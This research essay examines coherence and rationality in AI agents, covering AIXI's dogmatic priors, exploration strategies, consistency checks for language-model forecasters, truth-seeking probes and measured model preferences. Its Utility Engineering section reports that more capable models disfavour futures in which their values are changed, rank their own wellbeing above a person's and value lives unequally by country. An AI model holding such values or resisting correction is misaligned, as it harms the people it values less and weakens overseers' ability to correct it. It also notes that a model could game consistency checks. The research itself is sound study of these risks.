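No computer could carry this out exactly. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) treats AIXI as a theoretical upper limit on machine intelligence and explains that it is optimal in the sense that no other agent has a higher expected reward *under this prior*. Another agent may do much better in a particular environment. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) likewise defines AIXI as the best policy (a complete rule for choosing actions) for the weighted mixture of environments.

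AIXI's probabilities for what it will observe next can add up to less than 1, which complicates the claim that it is coherent by construction. According to *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the mainstream view treats the missing probability as the probability that the agent dies, which brings the total to 1. The coherence claim relies on this view. The paper proposes to read the gap as imprecise probability instead, in which case AIXI would not have a single credence in each outcome.

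### A safe action and a possible trap

A much smaller agent shows how it is possible to be coherent without being successful. It knows it is in one of two worlds, and it can take either of two actions. The safe action gives a reward of 0.01 per step in either world. The risky action gives a reward of 1 per step in the good world, but in the bad world it is a trap, because every reward after the agent takes it is 0, whatever the agent does. The agent's credence in the bad world is 0.995.

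| Policy | Reward per step in the good world | Reward per step in the bad world | Expected reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take the safe action | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Always take the risky action | 1 | 0 | 0.005 |

The agent takes the safe action because, by its credences, that action has twice the expected reward of the alternative. The reward is 0.01 in both worlds, so receiving it is no evidence about which world the agent is in. The agent therefore keeps its credence of 0.995 and makes the same choice for ever. If it is in the good world, it gets 1 per cent of the reward it could have had.

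More patience would not help, because the agent can never recover in the bad world. If it could go back to the safe action after a failed attempt at the risky one, it would lose only one step's reward by trying. The attempt would then be worthwhile as long as each step counted for more than about half as much as the one before.

None of this violates any condition of coherence.

| Condition | How the agent meets it |
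|---|---|
| Axioms of probability | Neither credence is negative, they add up to 1, and the agent is certain of logical truths |
| Bayes' rule | Both worlds predicted the same reward, so the credences should not change |
| Completeness | Every option has an expected reward, and any two numbers are either equal or unequal in one direction |
| Transitivity | The options inherit the order of their expected rewards |
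| Independence | Adding the same chance of a third option to two others narrows the gap between them but never reverses it |
| Continuity | A 1 per cent chance of earning 1 a step, and otherwise nothing, is worth exactly as much as the safe action |
| Economic enkrasia | The agent chooses the action it ranks first |

No bookmaker or dealer could exploit this agent. If the world is good, the agent's Brier score is about 1.98, where 2 is the worst possible score, but no other credences would be more accurate in both worlds.

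An agent can even get into this position by becoming coherent. Suppose it starts with credences of 0.995 in the bad world and 0.02 in the good one, and bases its choice on the second. It would take the risky action, which seems to be worth 0.02 a step. Before acting, it notices that its credences add up to 1.015 and lowers the second to 0.005. It now satisfies an axiom that it used to violate, but it also switches to the safe action. This saves it from the trap if it is in the bad world, but reduces its reward from 1 a step to 0.01 if it is in the good one.

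### The dogmatic prior

AIXI considers far more than two worlds, but a bad prior can still trap it. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) prove this by constructing a prior that makes AIXI stick to any computable policy they choose, such as "do nothing". They call this a dogmatic prior.

The construction starts from an ordinary mixture of all computable environments and adds one more environment. This behaves exactly like the ordinary mixture as long as the agent follows the chosen policy, but pays 0 for ever once the agent departs from it. The new prior gives this punishing environment a weight of 1/2 and the ordinary mixture a weight of ε/2, where ε is a small positive number. After rescaling, the weights are 1/(1 + ε) and ε/(1 + ε). Three things follow:

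- While the agent follows the policy, both components predict the same observations, so their weights never change.
- Departing from the policy earns nothing in the punishing environment and at most 1 a step in the ordinary mixture. Its expected value is therefore at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε.
- As long as the ordinary mixture gives the policy an expected value above ε, the only optimal action is to follow it.

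If ε is 0.01, the punishing environment has a weight of about 0.990, and departing from the policy has an expected value of at most 0.0099. AIXI will then follow any policy that it expects to earn more than 1 per cent of the maximum. It does so even though it gives positive weight to every computable environment, including those where departing would earn a large reward.

The theorem assumes that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that there are finitely many actions and observations, and that the discount weights have a finite sum. The policy must be computable, and AIXI stops following it once its expected future reward falls to ε or below. The theorem shows only that *some* priors have this effect. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) extends it to collections of environments that do not include their own mixture, by pairing each environment with a much more heavily weighted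 version that punishes departures from the policy.

Bad priors do less damage to an agent that only predicts. For deterministic computable sequences, changing the universal machine that defines program length changes the number of mistakes by at most a constant. A predictor sees the next item whatever it guessed, whereas AIXI sees only the results of the actions it takes. It learns to predict those results correctly, but it may never find out what other actions would have led to.

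A dogmatic prior can make AIXI perform badly even in a simple task, such as predicting binary digits for a reward of 1 per correct answer. The prior can hold AIXI to a policy that gets only every third digit right, although random guessing would be right half the time. Leike and Hutter note an exception for an agent that cares only about the next reward, since no later punishment can deter it. Another exception is an agent that looks further and further ahead in certain environments where every situation remains reachable from every other.

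### Why Pareto optimality guarantees nothing

Hutter proved in 2002 that AIXI is Pareto optimal, which means that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter later proved that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments.

No policy dominates another across all computable environments. If policy B does better than policy A in some environment, there must be a history after which the two choose different actions. Another environment can reproduce this history, then give a reward of 1 forever to an agent that chooses A's action and 0 forever to any other. This environment is computable because its program needs to store only one finite history and one action. A does better than B there, so B does not dominate A.

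For example, if the agent in the two worlds had a third action that paid nothing in either, always taking it would clearly be worse than always taking the safe action. But if we admit all computable environments, one of them pays 1 for ever to agents that begin with the useless action and 0 to all others, so always taking the safe action no longer dominates always taking the useless one. Dominance could distinguish coherent credences from incoherent ones because the only possible cases were rain and no rain. Here, for any two policies, each does better than the other in some environment.

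AIXI also gets the highest possible score on the Legg–Hutter measure of intelligence, which averages an agent's rewards over computable environments, weighted by a prior. But this holds only if the measure uses AIXI's own prior. Leike and Hutter show that AIXI with a bad prior can score arbitrarily close to the minimum on a measure that uses a different prior, and that an agent that does nothing can score arbitrarily close to the maximum if the measure's prior is chosen to favor it. They conclude that AIXI's remaining optimality properties are all either trivial or dependent on the prior.

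Some later papers overlook this. *Quantum AIXI* (2025) still mentions Pareto optimality as a property of AIXI. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) claims that AIXI eventually behaves optimally if the true environment has a nonzero prior probability. The agent with a credence of 0.005 in the good world is a counterexample to that reasoning, and Laurent Orseau had already proved in *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors* (2010) that AIXI can be suboptimal. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) is correct on this point and suggests adding exploration.

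### Forcing the agent to explore

A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *versions of aixi can be arbitrarily stupid* proposes a learning phase in which an operator overrides the agent's controls and makes it try various actions. A single forced attempt at the risky action would show which world the small agent is in. But by its own credences, the attempt halves its expected reward and has a 99.5 per cent chance of ruining it. An operator who knows that the world is good can safely insist, but the agent then depends on the operator's knowledge for its rescue.

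Thompson sampling makes the agent explore without an operator. The agent draws an environment at random according to its current credences, acts for a while as if that environment were the real one, and then draws again. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, prove that the expected gap between this agent's prospects and the best prospects still open to it shrinks to zero in every environment that has positive weight in the prior.

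The small agent has a 0.5 per cent chance of drawing the good world each time. It takes 200 draws on average to do so, and the chance that it has tried the risky action within 1,000 draws is over 99 per cent. In the good world, it then earns 1 a step for ever. In the bad world, it falls into the trap, where it counts as optimal because all actions are equally bad. Leike and colleagues advise taking such optimality "with a grain of salt". Their theorem gives no rate of convergence, and their proof that total losses grow more slowly than time assumes that the environment lets the agent recover from mistakes.

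Exploration can be wasteful even without traps. In a version of one of their examples, one lever always pays 0.99, and one of 100 others pays 1 while the rest pay nothing. Over 100 steps, an agent that always pulls the first lever earns 1 less than if it had always pulled the best one. Thompson sampling earns about 50 less, because it tries the other levers one by one.

The small agent also violates economic enkrasia when it takes the risky action. Its credence in the good world is still 0.005, so it chooses an option it expects to be half as good as the alternative. If it otherwise satisfies the same requirements as the agent that always plays safe, it is less rational by Broome's test of inclusion. But in the good world it eventually earns a hundred times as much per step. One could reply that an agent designed this way aims at long-run success rather than expected reward, so it would rank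 the actions differently.

Another agent, Inq, explores more when it expects to learn more. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) proves that, with probability 1, Inq's expected future reward converges to the best it can still achieve, if it looks only a bounded distance ahead. Leike and Hutter had listed this strong form of optimality as impossible, but the proof they cited covered only agents that never randomise.

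*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) shows that such guarantees require an agent to keep exploring, even when exploring can destroy it. An agent that must do well in the long run in every computable environment has to keep trying everything. Even if it has tried something a hundred times without success, there is a computable environment that fits everything it has seen and in which the next attempt leads to maximal rewards for ever. If some of the things it tries have a fixed chance of destroying it, one of them eventually will, unless the agent first loses the ability to bring about its own destruction. The proof assumes that the real environment does not offer near-maximal rewards for ever.

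The same paper gives an example in which it seems sensible to stop exploring. One action always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, and the agent thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that it will always give 0. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the second action at the start raises the expected reward from 0.5 to at least 0.5875. If it fails at step 100, another attempt is worth at most about 0.46, so the agent stops trying it. The agent might miss a better reward for ever, though not because of a dogmatic prior.

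A safer way to explore is to let someone trustworthy do it. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describes an agent whose real rewards lie between 0 and 1 but whose prior allows for rewards as low as a large negative number, −*L*. Once it is used to good rewards, it sees little to gain and much to lose from trying anything new. This is close to the fear behind the dogmatic prior, but here it is a safety feature. The agent hands control to a mentor whenever its expected reward falls to −1 or below, and also at random moments that become rarer over time.

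Ebtekar and Cohen prove that this agent eventually does at least about as well as its best mentor at almost every step. If *L* is large enough, it also never causes a catastrophe with a sufficiently simple description unless a mentor causes one first. But it also avoids harmless novelties, including achievements beyond its mentors. Its performance guarantee is relative to its mentors, so if they all took only the safe action in the two worlds, the agent could match them and still earn 0.01 a step.

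### Is a bad prior irrational?

The objection that the small agent was irrational from the start, because nothing justified its credence of 0.995 in the bad world, relies on a substantive requirement. An agent with a credence of 0.98 in the bad world is exactly as coherent, and it takes the risky action because its credence is below the 0.99 threshold. Coherence therefore gives no reason to call either agent's prior better than the other's.

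The requirement is hard to state. Requiring agents to keep an open mind does not rule out the dogmatic prior, which gives positive weight to every computable environment. Requiring a preference for simple environments is more promising, and Genewein and colleagues say that AIXI's standard prior follows from first principles rather than being an arbitrary choice. However, the length of the shortest program depends on which universal machine runs it, and one can choose a machine that yields a dogmatic prior. With ε at 0.01, programs for the original machine need only seven extra bits to run on the dogmatic one. Genewein and colleagues give the usual answer that changing the machine changes program lengths only by a constant, but they acknowledge that the choice may matter in practice. Leike and Hutter's theorem shows that a constant can be enough to permanently change what AIXI does.

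Leike and Hutter consider the dogmatic machine unnatural, but they know of no satisfactory definition of a natural one. One could require short translations to and from a reference machine, but would then have to choose that machine. The commenter on LessWrong denies that there is a single correct prior.

We can reject some priors as unreasonable even if no single prior is correct. An agent that is nearly certain, on no evidence, that it will suffer forever if it does anything has a bad prior by almost any standard. If rationality includes such a standard, the dogmatic agent is less rational than it could be, even though it meets every condition in the table. It cannot discover that its prior is bad by updating, because it never observes evidence against the threat as long as it does nothing.

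Even a reasonable prior would not guarantee good results. Suppose the small agent had learned that 995 of 1,000 similar agents fell into the trap. A credence of 0.995 in the bad world would then fit its evidence, and taking the safe action would be sensible. But if the agent were in the good world, it would still earn 1 per cent of what it could.

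## Language models made to forecast consistently

Unlike AIXI, a language model is not coherent by construction. A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to the next token (roughly, the next word) in a text. If you ask one for the probability that it will rain tomorrow, and then for the probability that it won't, the two answers may well not add up to 1. Before asking whether the model would be better if they did, we need to know whether requirements of rationality apply to it at all.

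### Can a language model be irrational?

No requirement of rationality applies to a toaster, so it can't violate one. In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) call such things arational and ask whether language models are arational too. They grant, for the sake of argument, that a model's internal states represent the world. This isn't enough for belief, because people also represent things they merely imagine. If you aren't the head chef at a French restaurant, you can imagine that you are without making a mistake, but believing it would be a mistake, because truth is the standard of correctness for beliefs.

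Pre-training teaches a model to predict a large body of text. The internal states of a model with no further training work properly if they help to predict that text, so a false picture of the world would not be a defect if it were the simplest way to predict the text. Hofweber and colleagues conclude that such a model has no beliefs and is not required to be coherent. Unlike the world humans learn from, the text also contains many contradictions, and a model that has learned it well is likely to reproduce some of them.

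Developers usually train their models further, often with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training makes highly rated answers more likely. Hofweber and colleagues argue that if the raters reward truthful answers, the model's states can acquire the function of being true and so become beliefs. Training on text selected for its truth or connecting the model to a camera might have the same effect. The ban on contradictory beliefs and the axioms of probability would then apply to the model as they do to us. Bayes' rule would not yet apply, because it is unclear what would count as evidence for a language model.

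As Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge, raters can reward only what they believe to be true. This weakens the argument, because the model's states might then have the function of matching the raters' opinions, which can contradict one another just as the text does. But if the argument is right, training for truthfulness changes which requirements apply to a model. Broome's ordering compares only states under the same requirements, so we could not use it to judge whether this training made the model more rational.

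To apply the axioms of probability, we also need to know what a model's credences are. The model assigns probabilities to tokens, not to propositions. Hofweber and colleagues propose to ask the model whether a proposition is true and add up the probabilities of all the ways it could say yes. They then divide this sum by the total probability of saying yes or no, which leaves out evasive answers. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.48 to agreeing that it will rain, 0.32 to disagreeing and 0.20 to saying something else. Its credence in rain is 0.48/0.80 = 0.6. If it is equally likely to agree and to disagree that it *won't* rain, its credence in no rain is 0.5. These are the same incoherent credences as those of the forecaster who could lose money to a bookmaker. The definition doesn't guarantee that the two credences add up to 1, so a model can violate the axioms.

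Violations are harder to interpret. A model trained for truthfulness was first trained on contradictory text, so its incoherence may be a failure of rationality, or the model may just have learned the text well. Hofweber and colleagues suggest training models from scratch on partly artificial text whose coherence researchers can control. They report that the probabilities of models trained this way seem to track how incoherent the text is, and they think this largely supports the view that rational norms have an effect. But models that were simply good at learning text would produce the same result.

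### Scoring forecasts by the profit they allow

We can test whether a model's forecasts are consistent without deciding whether they express beliefs. This would be useful for forecasts about the distant future, which nobody can yet check against the facts. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, built an automatic test that works as follows:

1. They collected questions with known answers about events after the models' training data ended. There were 242 from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold, and 1,000 that they generated from news articles.
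2. They used OpenAI's model GPT-4o to write logically related questions, such as the negation of a question or the conjunction of two. A language model first scored how relevant the paired questions were to each other, to avoid asking about unrelated events.
3. A further call to a language model rejected sets in which the questions did not have the intended logical relation.
4. The forecaster answered each question separately, and the researchers scored how badly its answers violated the relation.

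One of the ten kinds of check, the negation check, requires the probabilities of rain and no rain to add up to 1. The paraphrase check requires the same answer to a reworded question. The conditional check requires the probability of rain, multiplied by the probability of wind if it rains, to equal the probability of rain and wind together. The expected evidence check requires the probability of rain to equal the average of its probabilities if there is wind and if there isn't, weighted by how likely each case is.

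Paleka and colleagues score a violation by treating the forecaster's probabilities as prices that change when someone trades. A trader who moves the price of a proposition from *p* to *q* earns log *q* − log *p* if the proposition is true, and log(1 − *q*) − log(1 − *p*) if it is false. The score is the largest profit she can guarantee. If the prices never changed, as in the usual Dutch book, she could repeat her bets and earn an unlimited amount from any inconsistency, however small.

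Suppose the forecaster's credences are 0.6 in rain and 0.5 in no rain. The trader does best by moving the prices to about 0.5505 and 0.4495.

| Trade | Profit if it rains | Profit if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Rain, from 0.6 to 0.5505 | −0.0861 | 0.1166 |
| No rain, from 0.5 to 0.4495 | 0.0962 | −0.1065 |
| Total | about 0.010 | about 0.010 |

In general, if the credences in a proposition and its negation are *a* and *b*, the guaranteed profit is −2 log(√(*a*(1 − *b*)) + √((1 − *a*)*b*)). Paleka and colleagues count a check as failed if the profit is 0.01 or more, so this forecaster just fails. Credences of 0.89 and 0.01 are also 0.1 away from adding up to 1, but they allow a profit of about 0.057, because this measure is more sensitive than absolute distance when probabilities are close to 0 or 1.

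### More consistent models are more accurate

Paleka and colleagues tested eight models from 2024, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and several sizes of Llama 3.1. They asked most of the models for forecasts both with and without written reasoning, which gave 15 forecasters. Nearly all of these answered 5,000 sets of related questions, 500 for each check. Inconsistency was common even in models trained to reason, such as OpenAI's o1-mini, which failed more than half of the negation checks.

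They then compared violations with Brier scores, which here are the squared error on a single question. Always answering 50 per cent scores 0.25, and they left out forecasters that did worse. A positive correlation means that forecasters with larger violations were less accurate.

| Check | Correlation on questions from forecasting sites | Correlation on questions from news articles |
|---|---|---|
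| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Expected evidence | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| Conditional | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| All ten together | 0.62 | 0.49 |

A second measure, based on how far the answers differ from what random error would produce, gave higher overall correlations of 0.85 and 0.66. Consistency therefore seems to be informative about accuracy, although the negation check was unreliable and there were few forecasters. Consistency was also more informative than the models' error rates on a general knowledge test, which had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with the Brier score.

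These correlations compare different models. Paleka and colleagues attribute part of them to better models being both more consistent and more accurate. If greater ability produces both, we can use consistency to identify better forecasters, but making a particular model more consistent wouldn't necessarily make it more accurate.

### Making one model more consistent

To test this, Paleka and colleagues adjusted the forecasts of one model, GPT-4o-mini. For the forecaster above, the adjusted system would get forecasts for both rain and no rain, work out the trader's best prices, and report 0.5505 as the probability of rain. They repeated the adjustment up to four times, and the table gives average violations and Brier scores for the news questions after the fourth round.

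| Adjusted to satisfy | Negation violation | Conditional violation | Average over all ten checks | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 0.036 | 0.062 | 0.030 | 0.185 |
| Negation | 0.004 | 0.131 | 0.046 | 0.201 |
| Paraphrase | 0.024 | 0.071 | 0.026 | 0.175 |
| Negation and paraphrase | 0.003 | 0.077 | 0.031 | 0.202 |
| Expected evidence | 0.025 | 0.040 | 0.017 | 0.173 |

Adjusting for negation removed nearly all of that violation, but it more than doubled the conditional violation and made the forecasts less accurate. Correcting one relation can disturb another. For example, a model might give rain a probability of 0.5, wind if it rains 0.4, and both together 0.2. These satisfy the conditional check, because 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. But the model might also give a probability of 0.6 that rain and wind won't both happen, when it should give 0.8. The adjustment raises the probability of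 both to about 0.29 and the probability of not both to 0.71. The negation check now succeeds because these add up to 1, but the conditional check fails because 0.5 × 0.4 is still 0.2.

The loss of accuracy is more surprising, because removing incoherence in the right way is certain to improve the total Brier score. Adopting the trader's prices lowers the forecaster's total from 0.41 to about 0.404 if it rains and from 0.61 to about 0.606 if it doesn't. But the total covers both credences, and one of them can become less accurate. If it rains, her error on rain rises from 0.16 to about 0.20, while her error on no rain falls from 0.25 to about 0.20. Users care about the answer to the question they asked, not about its negation. GPT-4o-mini may judge negated questions less well than the original ones, in which case the adjustment would have passed some of those errors on to the original forecasts.

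The other two single adjustments slightly improved accuracy, and adjusting for expected evidence reduced the average violation on all ten checks. The accuracy gains may have little to do with consistency itself. Adjusting for paraphrase averages a model's answers to the same question in different words, and averages are often more accurate than single answers because errors partly cancel. Adjusting for expected evidence also uses the model's answers to further questions. Paleka and colleagues conclude that their adjustments do not reliably improve accuracy, or consistency on checks they did not adjust for.

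Guaranteed profit is a common unit for measuring all ten violations, which Broome's ordering lacks. By this measure, the system adjusted for negation is more coherent in one respect but less coherent overall. We could still dispute whether a violation that allows more profit is more important. The adjustment also changes only the system's reported forecasts, not GPT-4o-mini itself, so we can't infer from the experiment what would happen if someone *trained* the model to be consistent.

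Paleka and colleagues suggest training models to forecast consistently, but warn that a model could learn to pass the checks without forecasting any better. For example, a model that answered 50 per cent to every question would pass the negation, paraphrase and expected evidence checks. It would fail the conditional check, since 0.5 × 0.5 is not 0.5. They expect it to be difficult to pass many different checks without a consistent picture of the world. But they estimate that four rounds of adjustment on all ten checks would cost about $2,500 per question, even with a cheap model.

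### Searching inside a model for the truth

A model's answers may differ from what its internal states represent as true. For example, it might repeat a popular misconception because it saw it often in its training text. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to bypass the model's answers by using consistency to search for truth in its activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text.

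They started with a question such as "Are cats mammals?" and gave the model two versions, one answered "Yes" and the other "No". They then trained a probe, a simple formula that turns the activations for each version into a probability that the answer is true. The training used no correct answers. It only minimised the sum of two penalties, where *p* is the probability for "Yes" and *q* the probability for "No":

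- (*p* − (1 − *q*))², which is zero when the probabilities add up to 1;
- the square of the smaller probability, which is zero when the probe completely rules out one answer.

A probe could avoid the first penalty by always giving 0.5 to both answers. The second penalty discourages this, because probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 then have a total penalty of 0.25, while 0.9 and 0.1 have a total penalty of 0.01.

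Across five models and ten sets of questions, the probes were right 71.2 per cent of the time on average. The models' own answers were right 67.2 per cent of the time after a correction for bias towards one answer, and probes trained *with* the correct answers reached 83.7 per cent. When Burns and colleagues began the prompts with wrongly answered questions, the accuracy of one model's answers fell from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, but its probe did not get worse. The method doesn't determine which of the probe's two outputs means "true", so the researchers reported the higher of the two possible accuracies.

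### Consistent features that are not truth

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proves that any yes-or-no property of a question can satisfy this consistency condition perfectly. Burns and colleagues had assumed that few features of a model other than truth would do so. For example, a probe could give "Yes" a probability of 1 and "No" a probability of 0 if the question has an even number of letters, and the reverse if it has an odd number. The probabilities always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so both penalties are zero. "Are cats mammals?" has 14 letters and "Are cats birds?" has 12, so the probe answers yes to both with complete confidence, even though the second answer is false.

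A second theorem covers probes that are less than certain. Take any probe and any other way of answering the questions. Wherever the two disagree, replace each of the probe's probabilities by 1 minus that probability. The probe now gives the other answers, and its penalty is unchanged. (This requires a small correction to the second penalty, which otherwise favours low probabilities.)

The theorems show that such probes exist but not that training will find them, so Farquhar and colleagues ran experiments. They used film reviews, which a probe had to classify as positive or negative, and added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. On the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla, many of the trained probes learned to detect which word had been added, and accuracy on the reviews fell to chance. When the prompt instead mentioned what a character called Alice thought of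 the review, the probes predicted Alice's opinion.

A method that ignores consistency and finds the direction in which the activations vary most gave answers similar to those of the consistency probes. This suggests that the probes were finding whatever was most prominent in the activations, which in the original experiments was often the truth.

Further requirements might exclude silly features such as Banana and Shed, but Farquhar and colleagues expect the problem to persist, because representing what many different people believe would help a model predict text from the internet. A person's beliefs can be as consistent as the truth, so a probe could satisfy every requirement of consistency and still track what Alice thinks instead of what is true. They do not claim that their own probes found a representation of Alice's beliefs, since the probes may only have detected whether two words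 in the prompt matched.

### Labels that predict one another

A later method gets much better results by relying less on logic. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, ask a pre-trained model to label a set of claims as true or false without any correct answers to learn from. They look for labels that have two properties:

- The labels predict one another. The model should find each label probable when it sees all the other claims with their labels.
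- The labels are logically consistent. For example, two different answers to the same sum can't both be correct.

The score for a set of labels is α times the total log probability of the labels, minus the number of inconsistencies, where α is usually between 20 and 50. Trying every set would take too long, so the algorithm starts with a few random labels (typically eight) and adds or revises one at a time. It removes any inconsistency this creates and keeps the change if the score improves. Early in the search, it also accepts some changes that lower the score to avoid getting stuck. The researchers then train the model on the finished labels.

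The table compares the results with the consistency probes and with models trained on labels from people or from the benchmark itself.

| Task | Consistency probe | Labels that predict one another | Benchmark or human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging answers to questions about common misconceptions | 63.0% | 90.9% | 92.0% (benchmark) |
| Judging solutions to maths problems | 67.0% | 77.0% | 78.1% (benchmark) |
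| Judging which reply is more helpful and harmless | 53.0% | 68.0% | 65.5% (human) |

Wen and colleagues also trained an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet on labels produced this way. Another model rated it equal on average to an assistant trained on human labels, with higher scores on chat and safety and lower scores on maths and coding.

When Wen and colleagues removed the requirement of logical consistency, accuracy on the misconceptions task fell only moderately. On the helpfulness task, the algorithm then usually gave every claim the same label, because identical labels are very easy to predict from one another. They conclude that mutual predictability matters most, and that consistency mainly prevents such failures. In another task, which was to guess which of two blog posts a man had written, the human labels were perfectly consistent but only 60 per cent were correct, compared with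 about 80 per cent for the method.

Mutual predictability doesn't guarantee truth either. Wen and colleagues tested the method on a task in which the better of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun, and it did no better than guessing. The method can find only concepts that are already salient to the model, and mentioning the sun isn't part of the model's concept of a good poem. The objection about Alice also seems to apply in principle, since labels recording what some group of people believes could predict one another very well. Wen and colleagues accept that people would still have to check whether a model has understood a concept as intended.

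*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theory of when methods like this work. It defines coherence as the joint likelihood of a model's behaviours, which is closer to mutual predictability than to the axioms of probability. The pre-trained model serves as a prior, and making its behaviours more coherent amounts to finding a simpler description of them under that prior. The central theorem is that a model can improve itself this way if its prior approximates the process that generated the data well. The results therefore depend on the prior, as they do for AIXI. In the poem task, the prior was a poor match for how the researchers had chosen the better poems, so a coherent set of labels could still be no more accurate than chance.

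## Language models with coherent preferences

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) reports that more capable language models have more coherent preferences, and that some of these preferences express objectionable values. "Preference" here means only a tendency to choose one option over another, which we can measure without deciding whether a model wants anything.

### From choices to utilities

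Mazeika and colleagues wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, ranging from receiving a kayak to an asteroid hitting the Earth. They tested 23 models, including GPT-4o, as follows:

1. They showed a model two outcomes, A and B, and asked which it would prefer. It had to answer "A" or "B".
2. They asked repeatedly, usually ten times, and also swapped the order of the outcomes. The share of answers favouring an outcome counts as the probability that the model prefers it.
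3. Asking about all 124,750 pairs would have cost too much, so they concentrated on pairs that earlier answers had left close.
4. They fitted a utility function to the answers and checked how well it predicted choices they had held back.

The fitted function gives each outcome a mean utility μ and a variance σ², because models do not always answer the same way. The predicted probability that a model prefers *x* to *y* is Φ((μₓ − μᵧ)/√(σₓ² + σᵧ²)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If *x* has a mean of 1, *y* has a mean of 0 and each has a variance of 0.5, the predicted probability that the model prefers *x* is about 84 per cent.

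### Coherence and capability

The table shows how each measure changed with capability, which the researchers judged by model size or by scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test.

| Property | Measure | Result in more capable models |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | How decisively the model chooses, across both orders | Higher |
| Transitivity | Chance that three random outcomes form a circle | Lower, and under 1% in the largest |
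| Fit to a utility function | Accuracy on choices held back from the fitting | Higher |
| Expected utility | Gap between the utility of a gamble and the average utility of its outcomes | Smaller (correlation with test scores of about −0.68 when the model had to infer the probabilities) |
| Acting on utilities | Share of free-text answers that name the option with the highest utility | Higher, and over 60% in the largest |

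The result for transitivity is impressive. A model that chose at random within each pair would have circular preferences in a quarter of all triples, because two of the eight possible patterns among three outcomes are circular.

The first measure is further from its axiom, because completeness permits indifference but the measure counts it against a model. The forced choice also can't separate indifference from having no view. For example, when GPT-4o chooses between $3,000 and a car, it answers "A" whichever option is listed first. It picks the money if the sum rises to $10,000 and the car if the sum falls to $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues infer that it is indifferent between the car and $3,000. But if it were exactly indifferent, one extra dollar should be enough to make it choose the money, and they raised the sum by $7,000. Their example therefore also fits a model that has no preference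 between the car and a wide range of sums.

In another of their results, the larger models look less coherent in their choices over time. They asked models to choose between $1,000 now and various sums later. As models became more capable, their choices fit a hyperbolic curve better and an exponential curve worse. An agent that discounts hyperbolically might, for example, divide the value of a sum by 1 + 0.1*t*, where *t* is the delay in months. It prefers $1,000 now to $1,080 in a month, which it values at about $982. But it prefers $1,080 in 13 months to $1,000 in 12, because it values these at about $470 and $455. If it keeps discounting this way, it will reverse the second choice a year later. This violates none of the four preference axioms, but economists usually count it as a failure of rationality.

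### What the utilities express

To find the rates at which a model trades off lives, Mazeika and colleagues asked it about different numbers of people from different countries. For each country they fitted a curve, *U*(*N*) = *a* ln *N* + *b*, where *N* is the number of lives. One Japanese life is then worth as many American lives as it takes to reach the same utility:

*N* = exp((*b* for Japan − *b* for the United States)/*a* for the United States).

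By this measure, GPT-4o valued one Japanese life at roughly ten American lives, and one atheist's life at about ten Christian lives. It also ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Arctotherium's *LLM Exchange Rates, Updated* describes the original results as putting the value of a Nigerian life at roughly 20 times that of an American life.

These ratios are very sensitive to the fitted curves. If *a* is 0.5 and the two values of *b* differ by 1.15, the ratio is about ten to one, but halving that difference reduces it to about three to one. So the order in which a model ranks countries is probably more reliable than the exact ratios.

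The researchers also measured whether models accept changes to their values. They took pairs of outcomes that a model ranked differently, described futures in which its ranking had reversed, and checked whether it gave lower utility to futures with larger reversals. This pattern was stronger in more capable models, which suggests that they are more opposed to having their values changed. Mazeika and colleagues note that this is not evidence that present models actively resist such changes. More capable models also tended to give lower utility to gaining power by coercion, so not every value the researchers measured became more worrying.

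The preference axioms don't explain the unequal rates, since a model that valued all lives equally could also satisfy every axiom. The method may also exaggerate the connection between coherence and objectionable values, because it can measure an exchange rate only where choices are orderly. The researchers left out rates where the curve fitted poorly. A model that chose erratically would have no measurable rate, even if its choices were unfair.

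They also changed a model's values directly. They simulated a citizens' assembly, with language models playing people drawn from US census data, and trained a small Llama model to match the assembly's choices. The model's agreement with the assembly on new questions rose from 73.2 to 90.6 per cent. The share of its free-text answers naming its highest-utility option fell only from 36.6 to 30.0 per cent. The training thus changed the model's values much more than its tendency to act on them.

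### Adding a neutral answer

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, suspected that the unequal value placed on lives came from forcing the model to choose. They asked GPT-4o to compare lives from every pair of 11 countries on a four-point scale of preference with no neutral answer, and it again favoured some countries over others. When they added a fifth point for "No preference", it chose that point in every comparison.

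The forced choice can't be the whole explanation. If GPT-4o were indifferent and always answered "A", it would pick each country half the time across the two orders, and no ranking would appear. Mazeika and colleagues show that their utility functions fit much better when they average over both orders, as we would expect if models express indifference by always answering "A". Something must still tilt GPT-4o's answers towards some countries, even if only weakly.

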